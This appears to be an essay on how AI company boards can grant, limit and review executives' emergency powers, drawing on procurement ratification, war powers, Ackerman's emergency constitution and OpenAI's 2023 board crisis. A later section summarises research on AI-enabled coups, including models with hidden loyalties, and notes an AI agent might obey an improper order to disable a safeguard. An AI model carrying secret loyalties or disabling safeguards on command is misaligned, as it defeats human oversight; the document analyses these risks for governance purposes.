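### Paying for a purchase nobody authorised

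Higher limits help only officials who have the power to buy. Under the rewritten Part 1, a senior official can ratify an unauthorised commitment, such as the engineer's order for pumps during a flood, only if:

1. the government has accepted the goods or services, or has benefited from the supplier's work;
2. the official who ratifies the deal has the power to make such a contract;
3. the contract would have been proper if an authorised official had made it;
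4. a contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable;
5. the contracting officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees;
6. the money is available now and was available when the engineer placed the order.

If the pumps arrived, worked and cost about the usual price, the supplier will probably get paid. If the supplier charged three times the usual price because the town was flooded, the official cannot ratify the deal, even if the pumps were useful. The supplier may still recover something through a separate claims process.

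These conditions are much stricter than the company law on ratification, which lets a properly informed board ratify a bad bargain. Directors could apply two of them with little effort. Before ratifying the forensics firm's $5 million contract, they could ask someone who did not sign it to compare the price with other firms' rates, and ask the finance department whether the company had the money when the executive signed.

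The new text differs slightly from *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, which it is replacing. Under the old rule, officials could ratify a deal before the government had benefited from it, provided the benefit would come later, and an agency's procedures could waive the need for a lawyer's agreement. The new rule allows neither, but it no longer forbids agencies to use ratification "in a manner that encourages such commitments". That prohibition was useful, because staff will learn that they can ignore the limits if their agency ratifies every unauthorised purchase that turns out well.

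Public bodies can require a more senior official to ratify larger unauthorized commitments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *901.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, the head of a contracting office at the Department of Energy may ratify a commitment of up to $250,000, but only a senior procurement executive may ratify a larger one. A company's board could similarly let a committee ratify minor overspends and decide on serious ones itself.

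The FAR also contains a good model for granting emergency authority. A contracting officer can appoint a representative to monitor a contract. The appointment must be in writing and state what the representative may do and for how long. It must also state that the representative cannot pass the authority to anyone else and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. An executive who had read a similar letter before an emergency would have much less to work out during it.

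### When nobody answers

A rule that requires approval can fail because the approver does not reply. Under the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency that wants to depart from the rules for a whole group of contracts must normally ask the FAR Council, which writes the rules. The council has five business days to answer an ordinary request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. If it misses the deadline, the agency may go ahead.

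A similar rule would help in Delaware, where one unreachable director can block written consent. A board could tell its chief executive to notify all the directors before a long shutdown and to proceed if none objects within an hour. The directors' silence would not count as a board vote, so the chief executive's authority would have to come from the board's original grant.

But silence is poor evidence of agreement, especially in the middle of the night, so a board should accept it for a halt but not for a release of model weights. The federal rule makes no such distinction, perhaps because it mostly leads to contracts, which the government can usually cancel.

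Expiry dates raise the same question of what happens by default. The rewritten FAR has a sunset clause, under which every section not required by statute must expire after four years unless the council renews it. But Wiley reports that under the formal rule proposed in June 2026, unrenewed sections remain in force until the council removes them. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a guide from another law firm, also says that a section stays in the regulations until a new rule removes it.

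Officials have good reason to avoid automatic expiry, since a missed deadline could leave the government without purchasing rules. But without automatic expiry, the clause serves as a reminder to review the rules. A board that sets a time limit on an emergency action should decide whether the action will expire or come up for review, and write down exactly what staff must do when the time runs out.

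### Sixty days of war

The best-known American time limit on emergency power applies to war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long claimed the right to order shorter military action on their own authority. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to restrict such action. The president must tell Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities, and must end them within 60 days unless Congress approves them.

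Presidents have found ways around the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorized. In 1999 the Clinton administration bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past 60 days by arguing that they were too limited to count as hostilities.

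President Donald Trump used a different argument in the war with Iran (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel begin attacking Iran |
| 7 April | Trump orders a two-week ceasefire, which he later extends |
| 1 May | The 60-day limit is reached. Trump says it does not apply, because the ceasefire has ended the hostilities |
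| June | Both houses of Congress pass a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces |
| 7 July | Hostilities resume, by Trump's account |
| 10 July | Trump notifies Congress. His administration treats the letter as starting a new 60 days |

Attacks had continued after the ceasefire, and American forces were still blockading Iranian ports when the first deadline arrived. Trump wrote a letter saying the hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear in it that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). Opponents in both parties said he was misreading the law. The administration's reading would let the second period last until early September, more than six months after the first attack, without Congress having approved the war.

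The limit failed because the president decided for himself when the clock stopped and restarted. The same could happen in a company whose chief executive may waive a safeguard for up to 72 hours. The executive could restore the safeguard after 71 hours, declare the emergency over, and waive it again the next morning. A board can close this loophole by capping the total hours of waivers in any three months, or by requiring its own approval before the executive uses the power a second time for the same cause.

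The duty to notify has held up better than the time limit. The July letter was dated three days after the fighting resumed, so it seems to have missed the 48-hour deadline. But Trump wrote to Congress even though he rejected its power to stop him, and his letters gave his critics a dated statement of his reasoning to dispute.

A board's time limit on emergency powers is more likely to hold than one set by Congress, provided the directors are willing to enforce it. Directors can overrule their chief executive at a single meeting and dismiss one who ignores them. Congress can refuse to fund a war or impeach the president, but both are slow and politically difficult. The June resolution did not prevent the fighting from resuming in July, although the president's own party controlled both houses that passed it.

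### Who votes on renewal

Emergency powers can also last because officials renew them out of habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Such a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every president since has renewed this one, partly because the president who decides on renewal also holds the powers.

California's rule for urgent repairs is better designed in this respect, because the city manager uses the power and the council decides, usually every few weeks, whether it continues. The council must also end the emergency work as soon as conditions allow, so that contractors can bid for whatever remains. Sonoma County's *Appendix B* lists the votes that need more than a simple majority of the county board, including the four-fifths vote to delegate the power. This helps members notice that they are being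 asked for something unusual.

These requirements don't guarantee that council members will reconsider the emergency at each vote. After several meetings, they may well approve the manager's report as a routine item. It would help if the manager had to tell them what had changed since the last vote and what would have to happen before the emergency could end.

Some emergency actions take effect once and stay in place, so they never come up for renewal. Emergency software changes at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, are an example. Under Arbitrum's 2023 constitution, nine of the twelve members of a Security Council can change the software immediately to fix a serious flaw, without the vote of token holders that an ordinary change needs. The council must later publish a full report explaining what it did and why the emergency justified it.

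Arbitrum therefore puts most of its protection before the act, by requiring three-quarters of the council to agree. That threshold is hard to meet in the middle of the night, and a company whose model weights were leaking could not wait for nine people to answer. It is more reasonable for an irreversible step. The report is due at an appropriate time after the emergency has passed, with no fixed deadline. The delay protects the network, because an early account could show attackers how to exploit the same flaw elsewhere. An AI company would have the same reason to delay a public report on a theft, but not to delay telling its own directors.

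## When is acting first better than waiting for the board?

Arbitrum's Security Council needs nine members to agree before it changes any software, while a Californian city manager can hire a sewer contractor the same afternoon. Either rule can be right. Waiting for more people costs time, and letting one person act costs some accuracy and control. Acting first is better than waiting when:

h × (Tb − Te) > (qe − qb) × C + A

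The left side is the cost of delay, where h is the expected harm in each hour that nobody acts, and Tb and Te are the hours the board and the executive need to reach a decision. h has to allow for false alarms. If a theft would do $4 million of harm an hour and there is an even chance that the alarm is real, h is $2 million.

The right side is the cost of delegating. The executive chooses wrongly with probability qe and the board with probability qb, so qe − qb is the extra chance of error the company accepts by not waiting. C is the cost of a wrong act. A is the expected cost of misuse, which is the chance that an executive abuses the power multiplied by the damage. For example, a 1% chance of $500 million in damage would make A $5 million.

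### The Saturday case in numbers

All the figures below are illustrations, not estimates. The release column is for a hypothetical executive who wants to publish a model early, perhaps to help outside defenders.

| | Halt, full board | Halt, standby quorum | Early release, full board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per hour of delay (h) | $2 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Hours the board needs (Tb) | 18 | 3 | 18 |
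| Hours the executive needs (Te) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Executive's extra chance of error (qe − qb) | 20 points (30% against 10%) | 20 points (30% against 10%) | 2 points |
| Cost of a wrong act (C) | $20 million | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of misuse (A) | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Cost of delay** | $34 million | $4 million | $8.5 million |
| **Cost of delegating** | $9 million | $9 million | $25 million |
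| **Better choice** | Act first | Wait | Wait |

If the full board needs 18 hours, waiting costs $34 million (17 hours at $2 million each). Acting first costs $9 million ($4 million in extra errors and $5 million in misuse), so the executive should halt the cluster.

Acting first remains the better choice even if the figures change considerably. The harm could fall to about $530,000 an hour before waiting became better. The inequality slightly overstates the benefit of letting the executive act, because the executive may wrongly fail to halt, and the harm would then continue until the board meets. Even if all the executive's errors were of that kind, acting first would still save 70% of the $34 million, or $23.8 million.

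The cost of misuse is the hardest figure to estimate, and it's easy to set too low because an executive can abuse a power on any day, while the power prevents delay only in an emergency. Suppose misuse costs an expected $5 million a year and a real emergency comes once every five years. The expected cost of misuse is then $25 million per emergency, which raises the cost of delegating to $29 million and makes halting first only slightly better than waiting for the board.

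### Why halts and releases need different rules

Halting by mistake does little harm, mainly because the board can end the halt, but a mistaken release keeps doing harm even after the directors have voted against it.

This difference makes the executive's judgement matter far more for a release. Each extra percentage point of error costs $200,000 in the halt and $10 million in the release. With the release figures above, acting first would be better only if the executive's error rate was within about a third of a percentage point of the board's, a gap too small for any board to measure. For the halt, a rough estimate of the error rates is enough, because acting first is better even if the executive is always wrong and the board never is ($20 million plus $5 million is less than $34 million).

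So a board has good reason to write rules that let executives take restrictive actions without prior consent but require them to get consent before taking expansive ones. Executives also tend to gain financially from keeping products running and launching new ones, so they are more likely to misuse authority to take expansive actions.

Whether an action is restrictive or expansive is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. Deleting a model is restrictive but permanent. Giving a forensics firm a password is expansive, but the company can cancel the password within minutes, though it can't recover anything the firm has already copied. The two categories still work better than reversibility as the default test, with deletion and supervised access for investigators as named exceptions. People disagree about what they can reverse, especially when they are tired and want to act, but anyone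 can see whether an action gives more people access to a model.

If waiting cost more than about $1.5 million an hour, acting first would be better for a release too. But the person who wants to publish would be estimating that hourly cost during the emergency, and a wrong decision would cost $1 billion.

### A standby quorum

The halt column changes completely when the directors can meet in three hours. A standby quorum could make this possible: a small group of directors who take turns being on call and can lawfully decide for the board. In Delaware, it would most easily be a board committee, perhaps with two outside directors on call each week.

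With the figures above, waiting for the full board costs $34 million, acting first costs $9 million, and waiting for the standby quorum costs $4 million. The rota is worth $30 million in each emergency to a company that would otherwise wait for the full board, but only $5 million to one that already lets its executive act first. Waiting costs less than acting first only if the board can decide within five and a half hours of the alarm.

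A standby quorum shortens the wait only if the directors answer. When they don't, the company falls back on the 18-hour meeting, and the average wait rises quickly. If the quorum meets on time in nine emergencies out of ten, the average wait is 4.5 hours, which is short enough for waiting to be better than acting first. If it meets on time in only eight out of ten, the average is six hours, and acting first is better. Waiting is better only when the quorum meets on time in more than five emergencies out of six. A company can check whether its quorum is that reliable by telephoning its directors on one randomly chosen night each month.

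The table also assumes, too favorably, that the standby directors have the same 10% error rate as a full board that has had all day to learn what happened. If their error rate at three hours is 25%, the cost of delegating falls from $9 million to $6 million. Waiting is still better, but nearly all its advantage then comes from preventing misuse.

A fast board can also make it safer to act first. Suppose the executive halts the cluster after one hour and the standby directors review the halt two hours later. A mistaken halt would then last two hours instead of 17. If its cost shrinks in proportion, C falls to about $2.4 million. If early review also halves the cost of misuse, acting first costs about $3 million, compared with $4 million for waiting for the same directors. Standby directors may therefore be more useful reviewing a halt quickly than approving it in advance. They should decide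 on a release beforehand, because the two extra hours cost only $1 million and a later review cannot recover the files.

### When harm comes all at once

The inequality assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a thief who has copied 90% of a model's weights may still have nothing usable. Sometimes this doesn't change the result. If a complete copy would cause $36 million of harm and the copying is equally likely to finish at any moment in the 18 hours, each hour of delay adds $2 million of expected loss, as in the table.

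The executive should instead act first if the copying will probably finish soon. For example, if there is a 50% chance that it finishes between the first hour and the third, waiting for the standby quorum has an expected cost of $18 million. If the copying has already finished, halting the cluster can't prevent that loss.

Whether the executive should act first also depends on any known deadline. Waiting is unlikely to do much damage if the harm will come only after 24 hours, because the full board can meet in time. When the American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable, even a standby quorum that needed three hours to meet would have been too late. It is therefore more useful to estimate the harm likely to happen between the time the executive could act and the time the directors could than to estimate the harm per hour.

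### When stopping does harm

Halting a training run mostly costs the company money, but withdrawing a public model can hurt the hospitals and security teams that depend on it. That harm reduces the benefit of acting quickly, so it should be subtracted from h. In the Saturday case, if the halt cost users about $1.5 million an hour, subtracting that from the $2 million would make waiting the better choice.

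Some of that damage may also be permanent, which raises C. If a patient gets the wrong treatment during an outage, the directors can't undo the harm by restoring the service that evening. The argument for letting executives restrict first is therefore strongest for internal tests and training runs, and weaker for a product that people rely on for their safety. With such a product, the executive may be able to impose a narrower restriction, for example by blocking the dangerous use for everyone while keeping the service running for hospitals. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken decision without adding any delay.

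### If the board judges no better

Waiting for the board is supposed to lead to a better decision. If the directors are as likely to be wrong as the executive, waiting doesn't reduce the risk of error, and the only remaining reason to wait is to prevent the executive from misusing emergency authority. Even that may not justify the delay, because directors who approve whatever the executive proposes will approve a selfish proposal too, and the company will then suffer both the delay and the misuse.

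In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent, such as a board and its management, each try to find out which of several projects is best, and either may learn nothing. An informed principal picks the project she prefers, but an uninformed one does best to accept the agent's proposal, because a choice made without information might be worse. The agent then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

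Given these payoffs, the vote matters only when the board and the executive are both informed and want different things. If the board learns nothing, the executive's choice is adopted no matter who holds the vote. If only the board is informed, the executive follows its suggestion. Holding each side's effort fixed, keeping the vote is therefore worth E × e × (1 − α) × B, where E and e are the chances that the board and the executive are informed, B is what the best decision is worth to the company, and α is the share of that value the company gets when the executive chooses.

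Suppose, again using invented figures, that the right decision on Saturday is worth $20 million, the executive has a 90% chance of understanding the problem, and the executive's preferred choice would deliver 80% of the value. If the directors have a 10% chance of understanding the problem at 03:00, their vote is worth $360,000. If their chance is 80% by 20:00, it is worth about $2.9 million, still far less than the $34 million cost of delay. The board's vote is worth more on the decision to restart, when directors have had time to learn and waiting costs little.

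Aghion and Tirole find that a principal, such as a board, is more likely to rubber-stamp an urgent decision because it has little time to investigate. When approval is required, an executive who expects to be overruled also has less reason to work out what is going on, and may share less with the directors if their goals differ. Delegating the decision encourages initiative but reduces the board's control.

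Ratification corresponds to contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later, at some loss to herself. She stops it only if the agent's choice has lost her more than reversing it would. A board will therefore overrule a poor decision to halt a cluster if it can restart the cluster with little loss, but it will accept a fairly bad decision if it would lose a lot by reversing it. Once a model's weights are public, the board can't reverse the release, so ratifying it is a formality.

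The model fits an emergency imperfectly because doing nothing in it is harmless. An uninformed principal can reject every project and lose nothing, whereas the directors on Saturday lose $2 million for every hour they do nothing. The case for ordering a halt before the board decides is therefore stronger than the model implies. The model fits an early release quite well, since declining to publish usually leaves the company where it was.

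A poorly informed board can still benefit from having a vote. In a variation on the model, one project would do real damage and the agent can produce evidence that anyone can check. The principal can then refuse to approve any project until the agent shows that it is not the damaging one. Directors could similarly refuse a proposed release until they see test results showing that the AI model lacks the most dangerous abilities.

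Review can also make the executive's judgement worse. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) call this over-accountability, which occurs when a rational but poorly informed principal rewards bad actions instead of good ones. A board that sees the revenue lost in a halt but not the theft it prevented may punish a sound decision, and the next executive will learn to avoid similar ones. That would raise qe in the inequality.

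### Patrols and fire alarms

If the value of a board's vote depends on what the directors know, they need a way to get that information. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, members continuously look for misbehaviour, while in "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for someone affected to complain.

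In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins argues that members of Congress who rely on alarms, waiting for complaints, spend little time looking for trouble, can be sure that the trouble matters to voters, and get credit for fixing it. Members who patrol, inspecting agencies themselves, may find problems that nobody cares about. McCubbins also argues that alarms are likely to be better at keeping agencies to Congress's goals, because they bring targeted rewards and punishments. A legislature may therefore still control an agency that it rarely inspects.

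Critics take a less favourable view of this habit of waiting for alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) observes that responding to alarms "grabs headlines", while routine oversight takes time and wins few votes. Directors work part-time, so they have a similar reason to wait until someone raises an alarm, even though they do not need headlines.

Alarms work badly when the harm is fast or hidden. A farmer can complain about a regulation for years and eventually get it changed, but the owner of a hacked system may not know that an AI model is inside it, and the damage may be permanent by the time anyone complains. An AI company therefore needs continuous monitoring by staff and software to start the emergency response. Directors can rely more on alarms if somebody is certain to raise one. Regular briefings still help them, because a director who already knows how the cluster works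 needs less explanation at 03:00, which shortens Tb and lowers qb.

The most likely person to alert the board is the executive who has just used the power, and who also has the most to hide. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, studied when an overseer can learn from an informant who might lie. They found four conditions that help:

- the informant faces a penalty for lying
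- someone may check the message
- the informant and the overseer want similar things
- an informed person has taken an action that was visibly costly

Without any of these, the overseer learns nothing from the alarm. If inspecting directly is also too burdensome, an overseer who delegates in effect gives up control without meaning to.

A penalty for misleading the board deters an executive only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the lie is worth to the executive. If the executive would lose a $1 million bonus and a system log has a 20% chance of exposing the lie, the expected penalty is $200,000, which deters only lies worth less than that. Doubling the penalty would raise this to $400,000, but giving the head of security a direct line to the board would raise it to $600,000 if it increased the chance of detection to 60%.

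Executive pay gives directors another reason to treat halts and releases differently. An executive whose bonus depends on revenue loses money by withdrawing a product, so the withdrawal is evidence that the executive thinks the danger is serious. If an early launch increases that bonus, the directors would learn little from the executive's assurance that the launch was necessary, and would have to check the reasons themselves.

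Outsiders are also more likely to complain about some actions than others. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) examines how an uneven flow of outside information leads to uneven rules of political control. If an AI company wrongly withdrew a popular model, customers would complain within minutes and the directors could step in, but nobody outside would notice if an executive switched off a safeguard on an internal test. The board can therefore hear about the withdrawal afterwards, but before a safeguard is switched off it needs either a say in the decision or an automatic notice already in place that the executive cannot suppress.

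## How can emergency authority be abused, or left unused?

An executive with emergency authority might use it when there is no emergency, or fail to act in a real one. Precautions against misuse tend to make inaction more likely. If two people must agree before anyone halts a cluster, one executive can't halt it alone by inventing an emergency, but a thief has more time to act if either person is asleep.

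### How an executive could misuse the power

The simplest abuse is to call a business problem an emergency. Suppose a rival announces that it will release a powerful model on Tuesday. The chief executive argues that a less careful company is about to set the industry's standards, declares an emergency, and skips two weeks of safety tests to launch on Monday. The executive may believe the argument, but the rival's announcement does not make the company's own model any safer.

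Governments have stretched emergency powers in a similar way. *Back to Good* (Weitzman, 2021) describes President Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the southern border as a pretext to secure money for a wall. Simple majorities in both houses of Congress cannot end such an emergency if the president vetoes their resolution. In a company, a simple majority of directors can normally withdraw an executive's authority at once. But they will do so only if they know something is wrong, and they usually hear about the emergency from the executive who declared it. That executive might tell them that the danger was urgent but not that the head of security disagreed.

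An executive can also split up spending to stay under a cap. If the limit is $2 million per contract, an executive could sign three $1.9 million contracts with the same forensics firm and commit the company to $5.7 million without a board vote. The board could apply the limit to the total of all contracts from one event, but the executive might describe a theft and its investigation as separate events. A cap on all emergency spending in any 90 days is harder to evade because it does not depend on how anyone describes the events.

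Finally, an executive who can renew an emergency action alone may keep renewing it. Abuse is most worrying when an executive combines these methods. An executive who controls what the directors hear can make each renewal look routine, and each renewal gives the executive more time to spend money and shape the account of events.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed a way to prevent emergency powers from being renewed endlessly. Writing about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, he wanted governments to be able to detain suspects for a short time without making that power permanent. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet and consider the matter, for at most a week if it was in session and two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it by another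 two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two-month extension 70%, and every later extension 80%.

Ackerman expected the rising threshold to change behaviour well before a vote failed. An executive who will soon need opponents' votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who later vote to end the emergency can avoid looking weak by pointing to their earlier support for it.

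He also addressed the tactic of letting a power lapse and then claiming it again. After an emergency expires, the majority needed to declare a new one falls gradually, on the same timetable as it rose. A company could use this rule against a chief executive who restores a safeguard after 71 hours and waives it again the next morning.

On a small board, Ackerman's percentages translate into very few votes. These are the votes needed if every director takes part:

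| Directors | Simple majority | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

On a board of five directors, two of the three increases in the required vote make no difference. The board would do better to require three votes, then four, then all five, with time limits set in days or weeks rather than months. This method, like California's four-fifths vote, suits a decision to waive a safeguard but not a decision to order a halt.

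Ackerman acknowledges that the proposal gives an executive who needs opponents' votes more reason to hide embarrassing facts from them. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the majority of seats on oversight committees, with complete and immediate access to documents. The nearest equivalent in a company is a committee of outside directors who can read the incident logs without asking the chief executive.

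Ackerman drew partly on the Roman Republic. In a crisis, one of the two consuls who led the government could appoint someone other than himself as dictator for up to six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed past his term. Ackerman thought it would be odd for a modern country to replace its leader just as a crisis began. A company can keep its leader and still separate the roles by letting the head of security declare the emergency and the chief executive decide how to respond. This separation is weaker than Rome's if the chief executive can dismiss the head of security.

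Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that the plan would limit emergencies at all. Once the law lets politicians officially declare an emergency, they may find it hard not to. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few people might privately think the attack justified special powers, but a politician who told the victims' families that it didn't would look callous. After several false alarms, the public might see emergency declarations as empty gestures.

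They also objected that the plan gives the government sweeping powers for a short time, when preventing attacks may require "narrow but constant power", such as better daily handling of information. This objection applies well to AI companies. A permanent instruction to stop suspicious tests would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, and they could have used it without anyone declaring an emergency.

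Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem rules out his solution. A company could face a similar difficulty, because directors who are too deferential to refuse a renewal are unlikely to adopt a rule that makes renewals harder. The best time to adopt such a rule is probably before a new chief executive starts, when the directors have more bargaining power.

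### Breaking the rule openly

Ackerman would write special rules for emergencies. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would keep the ordinary rules and accept that officials will sometimes break them. Under this approach, an official who faces a grave danger may act illegally for the public good, but must admit it openly. The public, directly or through its representatives, then decides whether to ratify the act or punish the official.

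Gross worries that exceptions written into the law outlast the crisis that prompted them. An official who openly breaks the law instead leaves the rule in place. Because the official cannot be sure of forgiveness, he or she has reason to break the rule only when the danger is extreme.

Captain Little of the USS *Boston* seized a ship at sea on the president's instructions. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the seizure was illegal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him but did not legalize the seizure.

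A company that followed Gross would not grant emergency authority at all, so there would be none to abuse. The executive would halt the cluster at 02:00, tell the directors that doing so exceeded the executive's powers, and ask them to ratify it. But the executive would risk dismissal and a claim for the company's losses, and many executives would wait for the board instead. If OpenAI's on-call staff hesitated to stop a test they were allowed to stop, they would hardly have been more willing if stopping it had broken a rule.

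Gross's approach makes more sense for publishing a model's weights. A board would struggle to define in advance the rare emergency that justified publication, and a careless executive could cite any definition as permission. The board could instead forbid publication without exception. An executive convinced that only publication could prevent a catastrophe could still go ahead, but would then have to defend the decision to directors who had never agreed to it. The directors could punish the executive, but they could not get the weights back.

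Gross raises several objections to his own model. Officials who get away with breaking one rule may break others, and citizens may copy them. Someone willing to break the law may also ignore the duty to admit it. This last objection is the most serious for a company, because an executive can hide a disabled safeguard much more easily than a captain can hide a captured ship.

The threat of punishment also becomes a weaker deterrent if forgiveness is routine. American officials can be personally liable for violating people's constitutional rights, but Gross notes that the government almost always pays on their behalf. A board that ratified every unauthorised act would likewise remove the risk of punishment that is supposed to restrain its executives.

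### When AI replaces people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered a far more extreme abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the use of AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a very small group might succeed without human help. The leaders of AI companies would be unusually well placed to try.

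"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. A leader could build a workforce of AI systems that obeyed that leader personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that governments or armies later relied on. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, to themselves. The paper's recommendations include training models to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several independent groups.

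Emergency authority could provide an opening for such a plan. Suppose that after a theft the chief executive limits access to the company's best model to five trusted colleagues. This restrictive action may be sensible, but it also gives five people sole use of a very powerful system while everyone else expects secrecy. The board could reduce the danger by giving an outside director's nominee access to the logs of what the five do with the model.

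There is no public evidence that the leader of an AI company has attempted anything of this kind, so the argument depends on what AI may make possible. A milder version of the problem could arise much sooner. An engineer improperly ordered to switch off a safeguard can refuse or call a director, but an AI agent running the same system might comply.

### Why executives might not stop

The record so far gives more reason to fear inaction than abuse. While Piper Alpha burned, the managers of nearby platforms kept pumping oil. OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and Anthropic left Fable online past the government's 90-minute deadline. No AI incident with a public timeline involved an executive halting a system on a false pretext.

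Executives may leave emergency authority unused partly because a halt reduces revenue immediately, may breach promises to customers, and can cut the pay of the person who orders it.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that a company can pause under commercial pressure only if it has given someone the authority to do so, set aside the money, and decided what happens to anyone who bypasses the rules. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks investors to imagine a chief executive who has promised customers a new model and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more tests, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results.

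Sharma proposes that a company specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before releasing the model. Sharma adds that the chief executive should not be able to "proceed first and explain later". This objection concerns releasing a model despite a pause, so an executive could still use emergency authority to halt a system and explain afterward.

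Before the board approves a launch, Sharma would have the chief financial officer test whether the company can afford a pause by projecting how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash, financial forecasts and pay. Suppose a company has $2 billion in cash and spends $500 million a month. Its existing products bring in $300 million a month, and the new model would add $150 million.

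| | Launch on time | Launch 90 days late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly loss of cash | $50 million | $200 million |
| Loss over 90 days | $150 million | $600 million |
| Refunds to customers | None | $100 million |
| **Cash left** | **$1.85 billion** | **$1.3 billion** |

If a loan agreement requires the company to hold at least $1.5 billion, the delay would breach it. Directors can renegotiate the loan if they learn this months before the launch, but they will be under great pressure to approve the release if they learn it the night before.

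Sharma calls 90 days a stress test rather than a universal standard. It is a fairly demanding test for a launch, since the June 2026 order kept Fable offline for 19 days. But withdrawing products that customers already use would be much more expensive. If the company in the example withdrew all of them for 90 days, it would use up $1.5 billion before paying any refunds.

Bypassing a pause would trigger a prompt report to the responsible board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear penalties if the override was unauthorised. Sharma also suggests that business customers negotiate a right to know when a company materially changes the protections it promised.

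These recommendations come from one specialist, Sharma, who offers no evidence that companies that follow them pause more often. Commercial pressure also does not always prevent a pause. Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks in the same month that it began selling shares to the public, but its chief executive supported the delay. It is less clear what would happen if the chief executive objected.

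### Who could stop Anthropic or OpenAI?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about three years after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) asked legal scholars whether anyone could now stop either company, in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The directors might therefore hear about a release too late to stop it, even if they had the power to do so.

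Outside investors would find it hard to step in. According to Sharma, shareholders who want to enforce the trust's agreement in court must together hold at least 10% of a defined group of votes. They must have held those votes continuously for a year and must keep them until the case ends.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thought OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general gave its non-profit foundation more control than earlier proposals had. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill remarked that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation owns 26% of the company, so halting a major release could reduce the value of its investment.

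OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. This should help them judge a release on its merits, but it can't guarantee that they would stand by their judgment if staff and investors turned against them.

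### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

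In an independent review, the law firm WilmerHale later found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. It concluded that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving him a chance to respond.

In May 2026, several people involved in Altman's removal testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said there was no single cause. She described a pattern that included "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI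 Chat With Musk* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. None of these witnesses was neutral, but all three described a problem with candour, which a board depends on when it judges emergency actions afterwards.

Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year before the board removed Altman, but he signed the letter calling for Altman's return soon afterward. He testified that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

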